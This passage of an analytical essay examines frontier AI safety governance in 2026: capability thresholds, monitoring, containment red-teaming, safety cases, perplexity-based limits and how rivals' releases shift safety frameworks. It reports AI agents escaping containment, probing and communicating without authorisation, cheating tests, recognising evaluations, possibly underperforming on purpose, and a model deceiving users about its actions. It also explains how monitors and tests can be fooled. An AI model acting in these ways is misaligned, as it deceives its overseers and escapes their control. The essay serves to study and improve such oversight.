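Every workplace has several kinds of hazard, so Rasmussen expected each company to combine strategies. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack was largely evolutionary. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, explains that the company has restructured its research systems and now trains frontier models without live internet access. Learning from the last accident is reasonable as long as the next one is also survivable. A similar escape by a much more capable model might belong in the bottom row.

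The analytical strategy needs a well-defined hazard in a system whose structure determines how an accident unfolds. A confined agent partly meets this condition. It has to get through a sandbox, a virtual machine and a network perimeter to reach the internet, and engineers can list and test these barriers. Once it is outside, what happens depends on which systems it finds. Help with weapons is harder still to analyse, because the harm depends on an unknown user's skills and equipment. The strategy is therefore hardest to apply to the hazards that most need predictive analysis.

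### One threshold from definition to decision

A developer's first marker of the safety boundary is usually a capability threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what developers' safety frameworks share, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests, and an intention to test models in ways that do not underestimate their capabilities.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is a good example of a visible safety boundary. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for the risks OpenAI tracks: they must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement met these criteria. A model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical also needs them during development. Under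 the framework, the internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from preliminary tests that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet its stricter security requirements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also extended its new monitoring to all use of Astra with software tools. The final rating came 25 days after the preliminary one. Because OpenAI acted when it could not rule out the danger, it avoided running Astra under weaker controls while it looked for proof.

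The Hugging Face attack had happened only a few weeks earlier, so it is hard to say how strictly OpenAI would have applied the threshold in a quieter month. The company maintains that its changes were part of a wider tightening of standards.

The threshold had not helped in July. OpenAI had not rated any model Critical, so the framework did not require the safeguards during development that come with that rating. The agents did serious harm on the side of the threshold that the framework treated as safe. In 2025 OpenAI had listed long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance and the undermining of safeguards as "research categories", for which it still had to develop advanced tests. The last of these describes much of what the agents did in July. If a company sets thresholds only for measurable risks, it can leave a hazard without one because nobody yet knows how to test for it.

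The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for its legal duties, acknowledges that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, and that only the legal one depends on how much computing power went into a model. A regulator and an OpenAI manager could therefore see different boundaries for the same model.

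### Warning levels and tests that run out

If a company notices a threshold only when a model crosses it, it has no time to build safeguards. It can get that time by setting a warning level lower down. The right distance depends on the time capability takes to double (*D*), the interval between tests (*t*) and the time needed to build the safeguards (*w*). In the worst case, a model passes the warning level the day after a test, so the company needs

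warning level = threshold ÷ 2^((*t* + *w*)/*D*).

A company might set a threshold at tasks that would take a human expert 40 hours. If capability doubles every four and a half months, the company tests every three months, and new safeguards take six months to build, up to nine months could pass between a model reaching the warning level and the safeguards being ready. Capability would double twice in that time, so the warning level should be a quarter of the threshold, or 10 hours.

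The calculation is only as accurate as the measurement it uses. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task that the model completes half the time. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model had cheated. Sol would just have passed the example's warning level at the low end, and would be at almost seven times the threshold at the high end. The range covers more than four and a half doublings, or over 20 months of progress at the example's rate.

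Cheating is difficult to score because a model that finds the answer key has shown that it can get around a restriction, but not that it can do the task. For someone worried about containment, its ability to get around the restriction may be the more important result.

Tests also stop showing the limit of a model's ability when the model becomes too good for them. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs on Zero Energy, the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. That implies a true success rate of at least 76 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, but it doesn't show how much harder a network Astra could have managed. Zero Energy also took slightly longer to build than cyber capability was taking to double. Test builders who aim only to challenge today's models are likely to finish too late, so they have to aim for a much higher difficulty.

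### Models that recognise tests

A test of behaviour can also mislead if the model can tell that it is being tested. In a made-up case, a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of ordinary tasks. It recognises 90 per cent of tests and behaves well in all of those, so testers see misbehaviour in only 0.2 per cent of tests. If its successor misbehaves just as often in ordinary tasks but recognises 95 per cent of tests, they see 0.1 per cent. Managers could easily take this halving as evidence that alignment training is working.

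The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 advise developers to track whether models notice that they are being tested, and to set levels of recognition that would block further progress. Developers usually check for this recognition by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. The guidelines therefore also advise hiding this reasoning from the automated graders that assign rewards, since a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks could learn to leave out whatever lowers its score.

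OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it. OpenAI has said that Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor, and it regards this as a general pattern as models become more capable. This weakens both monitoring and testing, because staff who can't follow a model's reasoning also find it harder to tell when the model has recognised a test.

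OpenAI uses a partial alternative: classifiers that examine a model's internal activity at every token, rather than relying on what it writes, and refer suspicious cases to automated investigators. According to Help Net Security, the system adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. That gives a company in a hurry a reason to monitor less, so the pressures that move its operating point can also weaken its ability to see where that point is.

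### Attacking the safeguards and learning from near misses

A developer can also measure the other side of the safety margin by attacking its own safeguards. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries and contact agents they should be isolated from. Its September guidelines recommend using checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model still in training, as the attackers. This helps with the moving boundary because the attacker is then about as capable as the model the safeguards have to contain.

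The results go first to the engineers who can repair a weakness, as Rasmussen wanted. But a failed attack proves little if the attacking model deliberately underperformed, because it could have left a gap unreported. Planting known gaps would provide a check, since a capable model that misses several easy ones is either unreliable or holding back.

Near misses reveal weaknesses that nobody thought to test. On 20 September 2026, a research model in training got limited internet access through a fault in OpenAI's domain name system, which translates web addresses. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged the access within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

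In OpenAI's replay of the July attack, the new monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. The quick alert in September is better evidence that the monitors work, because OpenAI had already studied the July attack. But containment failed again in September, within weeks of the company's efforts to strengthen it.

OpenAI can now stop further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of an order. Deciding to give the order takes longer. As in June, staff may see an alert, understand where it comes from and still think the run can continue.

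Counts of near misses are hard to interpret. A company that doubles its monitoring may report twice as many near misses while becoming safer, and one that stops monitoring will report fewer. Outsiders would need to know how much activity the company monitored before they could treat a rising count as a sign of drift.

### Risk estimates and safety cases

Rasmussen relied on probabilistic risk analysis for accidents too severe to learn from by experience. This method estimates how likely each safeguard is to fail and combines the estimates. Testing safeguards separately takes far fewer tests than testing them together. If a safeguard passes about 300 realistic tests without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in a hundred (with 95 per cent confidence). Testing three independent safeguards to this standard takes about 900 tests, whereas showing directly that all three fail together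 less than once in a million times would take about three million.

This result holds only if the three safeguards fail independently. If a shared weakness defeats all three once in a thousand times, the overall risk is about one in a thousand, however well each performs alone. Nine hundred tests of the safeguards one at a time would not find such a weakness, so analysts also need tests that attack several together.

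Rasmussen wanted risk estimates to remain in use after a plant opened. Once society has accepted a predicted risk, managers must maintain the conditions that the prediction assumed. An AI developer could likewise treat an assumption such as "a monitor reads every agent's reasoning" as a condition to maintain, and check daily that it still holds. These checks would be useful even if the estimate of overall risk were little better than a guess.

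A safety case puts such assumptions into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring companies to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. This is the stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody predicted.

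The procedure gives several people a chance to object. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article on the guidelines, that a team member who did not write the case looks for flaws in it and prepares a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. The board's Safety and Security Committee can read the documents, and auditors get enough access to check them.

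Another of the rules comes close to what Rasmussen recommended. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a security hole, the company should have a plan for immediately pausing every run that relies on that safety case. A safety case for the ExploitGym run of June 2026 would presumably have included the claim that the agents were isolated. The message board that on-call staff found would have contradicted this claim, and the staff would then have needed a reason to continue the run rather than a reason to stop it.

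The vetoes are less certain protection. One belongs to a research head who wants the run to go ahead, and a leader who expects colleagues to object may leave it to them, much as the *Herald*'s officers each assumed that someone else had closed the doors. The September guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's framework of 18 November goes further and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before it goes to customers. But it says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting decisions, so it is unclear which ones the group will see.

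The blogger thezvi judged in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the guidelines might not be enough, but would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI fully implemented them. The same post describes how OpenAI did act on evidence about behaviour when it withheld a model that had deceived users about its actions and pushed ahead without permission more than its predecessor.

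### A common measure of capability

The markers described so far belong to individual companies. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a shared one on 22 November. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues for comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text it has not seen. If the model gives probability *p* to each token that actually comes next, then

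log-perplexity = the average of −ln *p*.

A lower log-perplexity is better. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, as if the model were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens at each step. OpenAI measured the values below mainly on its own internal code.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with this level |
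|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2.0 | Further major capabilities, as yet unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit that none would cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. One candidate for that milestone is a successor to reading the chain of thought. He thinks AI could greatly speed up research on this early stage of training as soon as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep pace. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit or date.

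Perplexity tracks how capable a model is likely to be, which is only part of what determines the safety boundary. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. A developer who sees the score fall can therefore expect new abilities, but cannot tell from the score what they will be or whether the safeguards will be sufficient.

Perplexity also misses improvements made after the first stage of training, such as learning to reason step by step. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Reasoning models arrived in that period, and abilities rose a great deal. A developer that watched only perplexity would have thought the safety boundary had not moved.

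Companies also train on different data and divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. But Microsoft, which uses OpenAI's tokens, was able to compare its MAI-2 base model with OpenAI's by testing it on the same text, with OpenAI's permission. It scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Other companies could report the number of bits needed per byte of text, which doesn't depend on how a model divides the text. But outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures while the test text is OpenAI's private code, and a public test text might end up in a company's training data.

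On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, extended the idea by proposing industry-wide limits. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they would base the first threshold on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and use perplexity alongside other tests. Such a threshold is better than a capability score alone because it compares what a model can do with what its developers can still monitor. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit would be, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

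### When a threshold becomes a target

Rasmussen thought that working close to a known boundary could be safer than keeping a wide margin that erodes. Whether this is true for a particular company depends on how accurately it can measure the boundary. For example, one company might start with a margin of 6 and lose 1 a quarter without noticing, while another measures the boundary every quarter and holds its margin at 2. The second company takes more risk during the first year but is safer after that, as long as its measurements are never wrong by more than 2. If they can be wrong by 5, it may already be past the boundary while its records show a margin of 2.

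Measurements of frontier models currently look more like the second case, as METR's range for Sol shows. Rasmussen's argument is therefore a good reason to spend more on measurement, but not to run a powerful model close to a threshold today. The argument is more persuasive for containment, where engineers can repeatedly attack a barrier and fix the flaws they find.

A visible threshold can also make measurement worse. If crossing it brings expensive safeguards or a delay, staff have a reason to hope for a result just below it, and they can get one without falsifying anything. If a test wrongly clears a dangerous model one time in five, a team that finds fault with each bad result and tests again, up to five times in all, has a 67 per cent chance of clearing the model (1 − 0.8⁵, if the errors are independent). The team could prevent this by fixing the number of tests in advance and reporting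 every result. A company can avoid a threshold more easily by rewording it, and competition gives it reasons to do so.

Developers now work hard to lower perplexity, but a limit would give them a reason to keep it just above the permitted minimum and improve the model through reinforcement learning, whose gains the score hardly reflects. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI found, it had rewarded some of the probing and unauthorised communication that preceded the July attack. Unless other measures covered this stage, the limit could push effort towards the part of training where misbehaviour is harder to prevent.

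Targets do less harm when meeting them requires becoming safer. If attackers keep changing their methods and the engineer doesn't choose the attackers, an engineer who wants containment to survive next month's attack has to strengthen it. Monitoring milestones only partly meet this condition, because a company could pass either by making its models easier to understand or by training them to write reassuring reasoning. To tell which it did, testers need tasks the developer has not seen and a way to compare what a model wrote with what it did. They also need to see failed and abandoned tests, which is one argument for embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access to a company.

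## How competitors' releases change the margin a developer accepts

A developer that cannot measure the safety boundary well still has to decide how much protection is enough, and the easiest guide is what its rivals have already released. In the race models, companies cut safety because others are close behind. A rival's release can also change how much testing a company's staff consider normal, even when they don't feel hurried.

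### How a ratchet works

In a ratchet, competitors copy each other's cuts to safety margins and seldom reverse them. Suppose most developers test a new model for six weeks before release, and one releases its model after two. No visible harm follows. Two weeks now looks like an acceptable test, and a manager elsewhere who asks for six has to explain why her company needs three times as long as its competitor. Her company shortens its tests, and then others do. A company that then returned to six weeks alone would give up a month of sales, and customers who cannot see the difference would give it little credit.

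When a developer shortens its testing because a rival did so without an accident, the process resembles normalization of deviance, except that the reassuring experience belongs to another company, which makes it poor evidence. If shorter testing gave each release a 2 per cent chance of causing a serious accident, there would still be an 82 per cent chance of ten releases in a row without one. The rival may also have had protections that outsiders could not see. Competitors can read each other's system cards and published policies but cannot see each other's internal monitoring, so a company may copy a short test without the monitoring that made it adequate.

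The next example uses invented numbers. Developers A, B and C start with safety margins of 10, 8 and 6, and each quarter every developer closes half the gap between its own margin and the lowest one. In the third column, C also relaxes its margin from 6 to 5 in the second quarter. The last column omits that change, but each developer also closes a quarter of the gap to the highest margin, so tightening spreads too.

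| Quarter | Only relaxation spreads (A, B, C) | C also relaxes to 5 (A, B, C) | Tightening spreads too (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 8, 6 | 10, 8, 6 | 10, 8, 6 |
| 1 | 8, 7, 6 | 8, 7, 6 | 8, 7.5, 7 |
| 2 | 7, 6.5, 6 | 7, 6.5, 5 | 7.5, 7.38, 7.25 |
| 3 | 6.5, 6.25, 6 | 6, 5.75, 5 | 7.38, 7.34, 7.31 |
| Eventually | 6, 6, 6 | 5, 5, 5 | 7.33, 7.33, 7.33 |

When only relaxation spreads, A loses 4 points of margin although C, the least careful company, has done nothing new. C's further relaxation then moves every company's margin towards 5, and C cannot easily reverse this. If C went back to 6 after the others had reached 5, the same rule would lower C's margin to 5.5 after one quarter and 5.25 after two.

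When tightening spreads too, the result depends on which kind of copying is stronger. If companies close a fraction *d* of the gap to the lowest margin each quarter and a fraction *u* of the gap to the highest (with *d* + *u* no greater than 1), they all approach

final margin = (*u* × highest + *d* × lowest) / (*u* + *d*).

With equal fractions, the three developers settle at 8. If C had started at 5, they would settle at 7.5, so one careless developer does much less damage. But copying alone can never take the group above the highest margin one of them already had. If A first raised its margin to 12 on its own, equal copying would bring everyone to 9.

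The two fractions probably differ between safeguards, since some are easier for rivals to see and some take far more time. The example also leaves out rising capability, which would reduce all three margins at once.

### Safety frameworks that take rivals into account

In April 2025 OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to its Preparedness Framework. Marginal risk is the danger that one company's model adds to the danger other models already pose. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a model of High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to its own, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires for that capability. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support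 that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision the day after OpenAI published it. OpenAI is not known to have used the provision, and because it would have to announce any use, the lack of an announcement is some evidence that it has not.

OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the rival, so it could not use this clause to become the least protective company, but it could still lower its safeguards almost to the level of the company that is. The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it looks if OpenAI applies it to one change at a time. Ten changes that each raised the risk by 3 per cent might each seem too small to matter, but together they would raise it by about a third.

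Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", and OpenAI does not attach the same conditions to this step. A rival's release could therefore change a single decision without OpenAI announcing a change of standard. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, which might reveal the influence. In 2026 OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, though it began rewriting the framework in August.

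Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made a larger change. Earlier versions committed Anthropic "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take whatever others do from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

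The difference between what Anthropic recommends to developers and what it commits to itself is greatest for the most powerful systems. For AI that could automate the work of a top research team, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that the AI would not make any group of users, even one backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for that stage includes ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of critical development work and an outside review, but the company does not guarantee that it will meet the recommendation.

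Three promises in an appendix depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, currently defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one. The third applies more widely.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Whether it would delay a model |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, while Anthropic has one or is about to | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
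| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes |
| Strong evidence that one competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt for similar or less effort | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Two of these promises would make Anthropic match more careful competitors, but under very different conditions. Anthropic would delay a model until it matches its competitors only if it had evidence that all of them were careful, so one careless company would release it from that promise. As in the invented example, the outcome depends on the competitor with the lowest margin. One good competitor is enough to trigger the last promise, but that promise excludes any safeguard that would be harder for Anthropic to adopt than it was for the competitor.

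Anthropic's promise for when it is in the lead applies only if it has clear evidence that it is ahead, but lapses if it merely stops believing that it is. If future leads are as short as the median of about seven weeks that Epoch AI found, the promise will rarely apply for long.

Anthropic has stricter procedures than OpenAI for relying on marginal risk. Normally its chief executive and the official in charge of the policy approve a risk report. If the argument that rivals pose similar dangers anyway plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve it. Anthropic must then describe its competitors' models and safeguards and report what it has done to encourage regulation. It also intends to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk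 from rivals' models. Unlike OpenAI, however, it does not promise to remain more protective than the rival it is responding to.

According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the three revisions between April and May strengthened the trust's role in outside review and clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. None restored the old pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, from July 2026, still has the appendix on competitors.

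A framework can also account for rivals' releases in how it defines a threshold. METR quotes Meta's policy, which bases its thresholds on how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If the alternatives include models that rivals have already released, the first model able to help with an attack crosses the threshold, but an equally able model released a month later may not. The developer doesn't have to invoke a clause or announce anything, so outsiders could easily miss the change.

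Some developers set thresholds against baselines that a rival's release cannot change. For one of its thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with that in a world without generative AI. For its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021.

xAI's policy relies heavily on numerical test scores. METR's comparison of December 2025 lists xAI among the companies with conditions for halting a release, but not among those with conditions for halting development. A company that has made no such promise has less to relax when a rival goes ahead.

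### When one company's restraint would be futile

Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge is that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, those others would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that earlier versions had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone.

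*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, also describes how the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Admitting it could oblige the company to pause or take very costly precautions. That incentive would exist even if Anthropic had no competitors.

Whether one developer's restraint is futile depends first on the hazard. In an invented example, a careless developer's own agents have a 6 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, and a careful developer's have a 2 per cent chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 7.9 per cent. If the careful developer becomes equally careless, the chance rises to 11.6 per cent. Its restraint therefore lowers the risk by almost four percentage points, even though its rival remains careless.

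The argument applies better to misuse, where a rival's unfiltered model makes a company's refusals less effective at preventing harm, just as an open-weight model does. This holds only if the company's and the rival's models are available to the same people and similarly useful for the same attack.

The safeguard must also set the company back enough to threaten its position. A pause of several months might do that, but an extra monitor or a rule requiring approval to restart a test probably would not, so the argument is not a reason to drop those.

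The company also has to gain more safety from its influence than it loses by relaxing its own standard. In the example, the formerly careful company would have to persuade its rival to adopt the standard it has just abandoned, bringing the rival's risk down from 6 per cent to 2, just to restore the original total. Shared research or a law that reduced both companies' risks from 6 to 4 per cent would have the same effect and seems more achievable. A company that uses this argument should be able to name the research or law it expects its influence to produce.

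The hardest condition to meet is that rivals would behave the same way whatever the company did. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis in terms of the dangers "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If two careful companies each assume that the other will unavoidably relax its precautions, both may do so, and the total risk in the example rises from 4 to 11.6 per cent. Each company's reasoning would look correct afterwards, because the other did relax.

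Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, disputes that the companies are merely responding to circumstances. He told Axios that it was "their fault that we have the race condition in the first place", because they had stalled regulation instead of pushing to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Amodei says Anthropic has long advocated rules on risk assessment. Whoever is right, a company that helps to shape the rules has some influence over its rivals' behaviour.

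Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it was changing its policy in anticipation and did not point to a reckless release by a rival. Planning ahead is sensible, but Anthropic could have kept the pledge until it had confirmed a defined change in its rivals' behaviour, much as OpenAI's clause requires. GovAI's point about incentives is the best defence of acting sooner, because a pledge does little good if it makes a company reluctant to recognise the danger.

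The order of publication is weak evidence that Anthropic copied OpenAI's clause. The clause came ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, but Anthropic had reserved the right to revise its commitments well before OpenAI published it.

### When developers copy stronger safeguards

The clearest case of developers copying a competitor's safer practice is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to produce one, and four more made the same promise later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks.

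OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* credited other organisations for publishing responsible scaling policies and encouraged the industry to adopt similar approaches. The 2025 version noted that OpenAI's new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled those Anthropic had introduced six months earlier, and that Meta's framework had partly inspired OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track. The same version also allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards in response to competitors.

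Government action was a cause alongside competition. Governments obtained promises from developers at the Seoul summit, and California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. A company can no longer quietly withdraw its framework, which helps prevent safety gains from being reversed. The law's effect is limited because each developer still decides what its framework says. The blogger thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for the California law in addition to its own policy, and worries that a company could satisfy the law with one document and run its business by another.

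In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how practices spread through recruitment, as part of what he calls a "race to the top". He asks candidates who join because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. The mechanism is plausible because leading researchers are scarce, but the account reflects well on Amodei's own company, and only its rivals know why they changed. Thezvi also suspects that candidates may mention a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate its importance.

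The commitment to embedded evaluators spread more quickly. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to them without waiting for others, and asked governments to make its competitors do the same. OpenAI soon matched the pledge voluntarily. By December, according to thezvi, both companies were giving evaluators less than the employee-like access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. If so, each company may now find it easier to offer limited access because the other does.

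Restrictions on the most dangerous models are harder to attribute to copying. OpenAI restricted Astra's cybersecurity work in September, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that by 30 November Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Both companies' agents had broken into other organisations earlier that year, so either company might have acted without the other's example. An analyst would need evidence like OpenAI's notes crediting Anthropic and Meta, or internal messages that cite the rival's decision, to show copying.

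Anthropic also strengthened at least one safeguard after loosening its pledge. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that on 6 October, almost three months early, the company met a goal for testing its filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. The goal was an automated method that finds ways round the filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding such flaws. Anthropic judged the result itself, but the improvement is hard to reconcile with the idea that relaxing one promise soon weakens every other safeguard.

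### Which safeguards spread and which give way

METR's comparison shows that companies had copied some parts of the frameworks more widely than others. All twelve companies included protections for released models and some form of accountability. Nine had conditions for halting a release, eight had conditions for halting development, and seven said they intended to draw out a model's full abilities in tests. Anthropic was one of the eight with conditions for halting development, and within three months it had made its promise to halt depend on its competitors.

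This pattern suggests that whether developers copy a safety practice depends mostly on how much time it takes. A company can adopt a reporting format or a better way to attack its own filters without falling behind, and once one developer has published a method, others can adopt it more easily. Visibility also helps, because recruits and customers can reward a practice only if they know about it. The evidence therefore supports the view that developers copy safer practices from one another in the case of published frameworks, risk reports and, at least in what they promise, access for outside evaluators.

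The evidence suggests that promises to hold a model back regardless of what rivals do are weakening. Anthropic gave up such a promise, and OpenAI allowed for weaker safeguards. These are changes in written commitments, and no published case shows the full ratchet, in which a developer releases a model carelessly, nothing goes wrong for a while, and a competitor then cites that release when weakening its own safeguards.

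There is little evidence on whether competitors' releases change the margin a developer accepts in containment and internal monitoring. Developers could see little of one another's arrangements before the incidents of 2026, so they had little to copy.

The companies seem to doubt that if one of them delays, the others will follow. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman discussed with his staff in September a voluntary pause coordinated with rival developers, whose agreement might be hard to get. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI later called for common standards so that companies that spend longer on testing and security would not be at a disadvantage.

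After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using it for research to make later models more capable. If competitors adopted the same wait before any law required it, that would be good evidence that developers can influence each other to lengthen delays as well as shorten them.

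## Testing the claim that racing makes AI safer

Rasmussen described concern for safety as a counter-gradient that holds an organisation back from the safety boundary. At a frontier developer, the same concern can push the company towards that boundary, because staff who believe their company is more careful than its rivals may conclude that keeping it ahead is the safest thing they can do.

### How concern for safety can add to the pressure for speed

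Shaya Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before leaving in late summer 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes the company's staff and leaders as sincerely altruistic, and thinks the problem begins with that altruism. People who expect Anthropic to do more good than its competitors can more easily justify compromising on safety to keep it at the frontier. According to the letter, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding up its advance, and eventually came to see pushing ahead as desirable.

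An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Cost and effort together push a company towards the safety boundary with a strength of 5, and concern for safety pushes back with a strength of 4, so the net push is 1. If a quarter of that concern goes into speed instead, the net push rises to 3. In general,

net push = *g* − (1 − 2*f*)*k*,

where *g* is the combined strength of the cost and effort gradients, *k* is the strength of the concern for safety, and *f* is the share of it that favours speed. When *f* reaches a half, concern for safety no longer holds the company back at all. If everyone is persuaded, the net push is 9, which is more than the 5 the company would face if nobody cared about safety.

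The belief also weakens objections. When an engineer asks for two more weeks of testing, an ordinary company weighs safety against money, but at a company that sees itself as the careful one, colleagues can answer that the delay would help a less careful rival. The Associated Press's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) quotes Joe Benton, who had just left an Anthropic safety team, on safety researchers who feel trapped. If their companies stop, "less conscientious people take their place", and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

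Zarkesh and Benton both quit, so they are more likely than their former colleagues to doubt the reasoning. The arithmetic also covers only one company. If that company's lead makes rivals more careful, or keeps a dangerous technology from a dictator, the total risk could fall even as the company's own safety margin shrinks. Judging whether that would happen requires assessing the arguments themselves.

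### Leading in order to improve the industry

OpenAI's 2018 charter argued that the company had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence AGI's effect on society, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) added that the most serious safety problems might appear only in very capable models, so researchers need such models to study those problems.

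Amodei's current version of the claim is the "race to the top". By this Amodei means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition for recruits, customers and good publicity to make rivals adopt them, rather than building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. For this to make the world safer, researchers must need frontier models, rivals must adopt the practices, and the benefit must outweigh the danger from faster progress. Amodei accepts that a company in the lead "also accelerates the field".

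Researchers need the models, but they don't have to work for a company that builds them. Three outsiders learned a great deal about OpenAI's agents in six days at the company. Still, outsiders depend on a developer's permission and can rarely change how a model is trained, so a developer has an advantage in some safety research.

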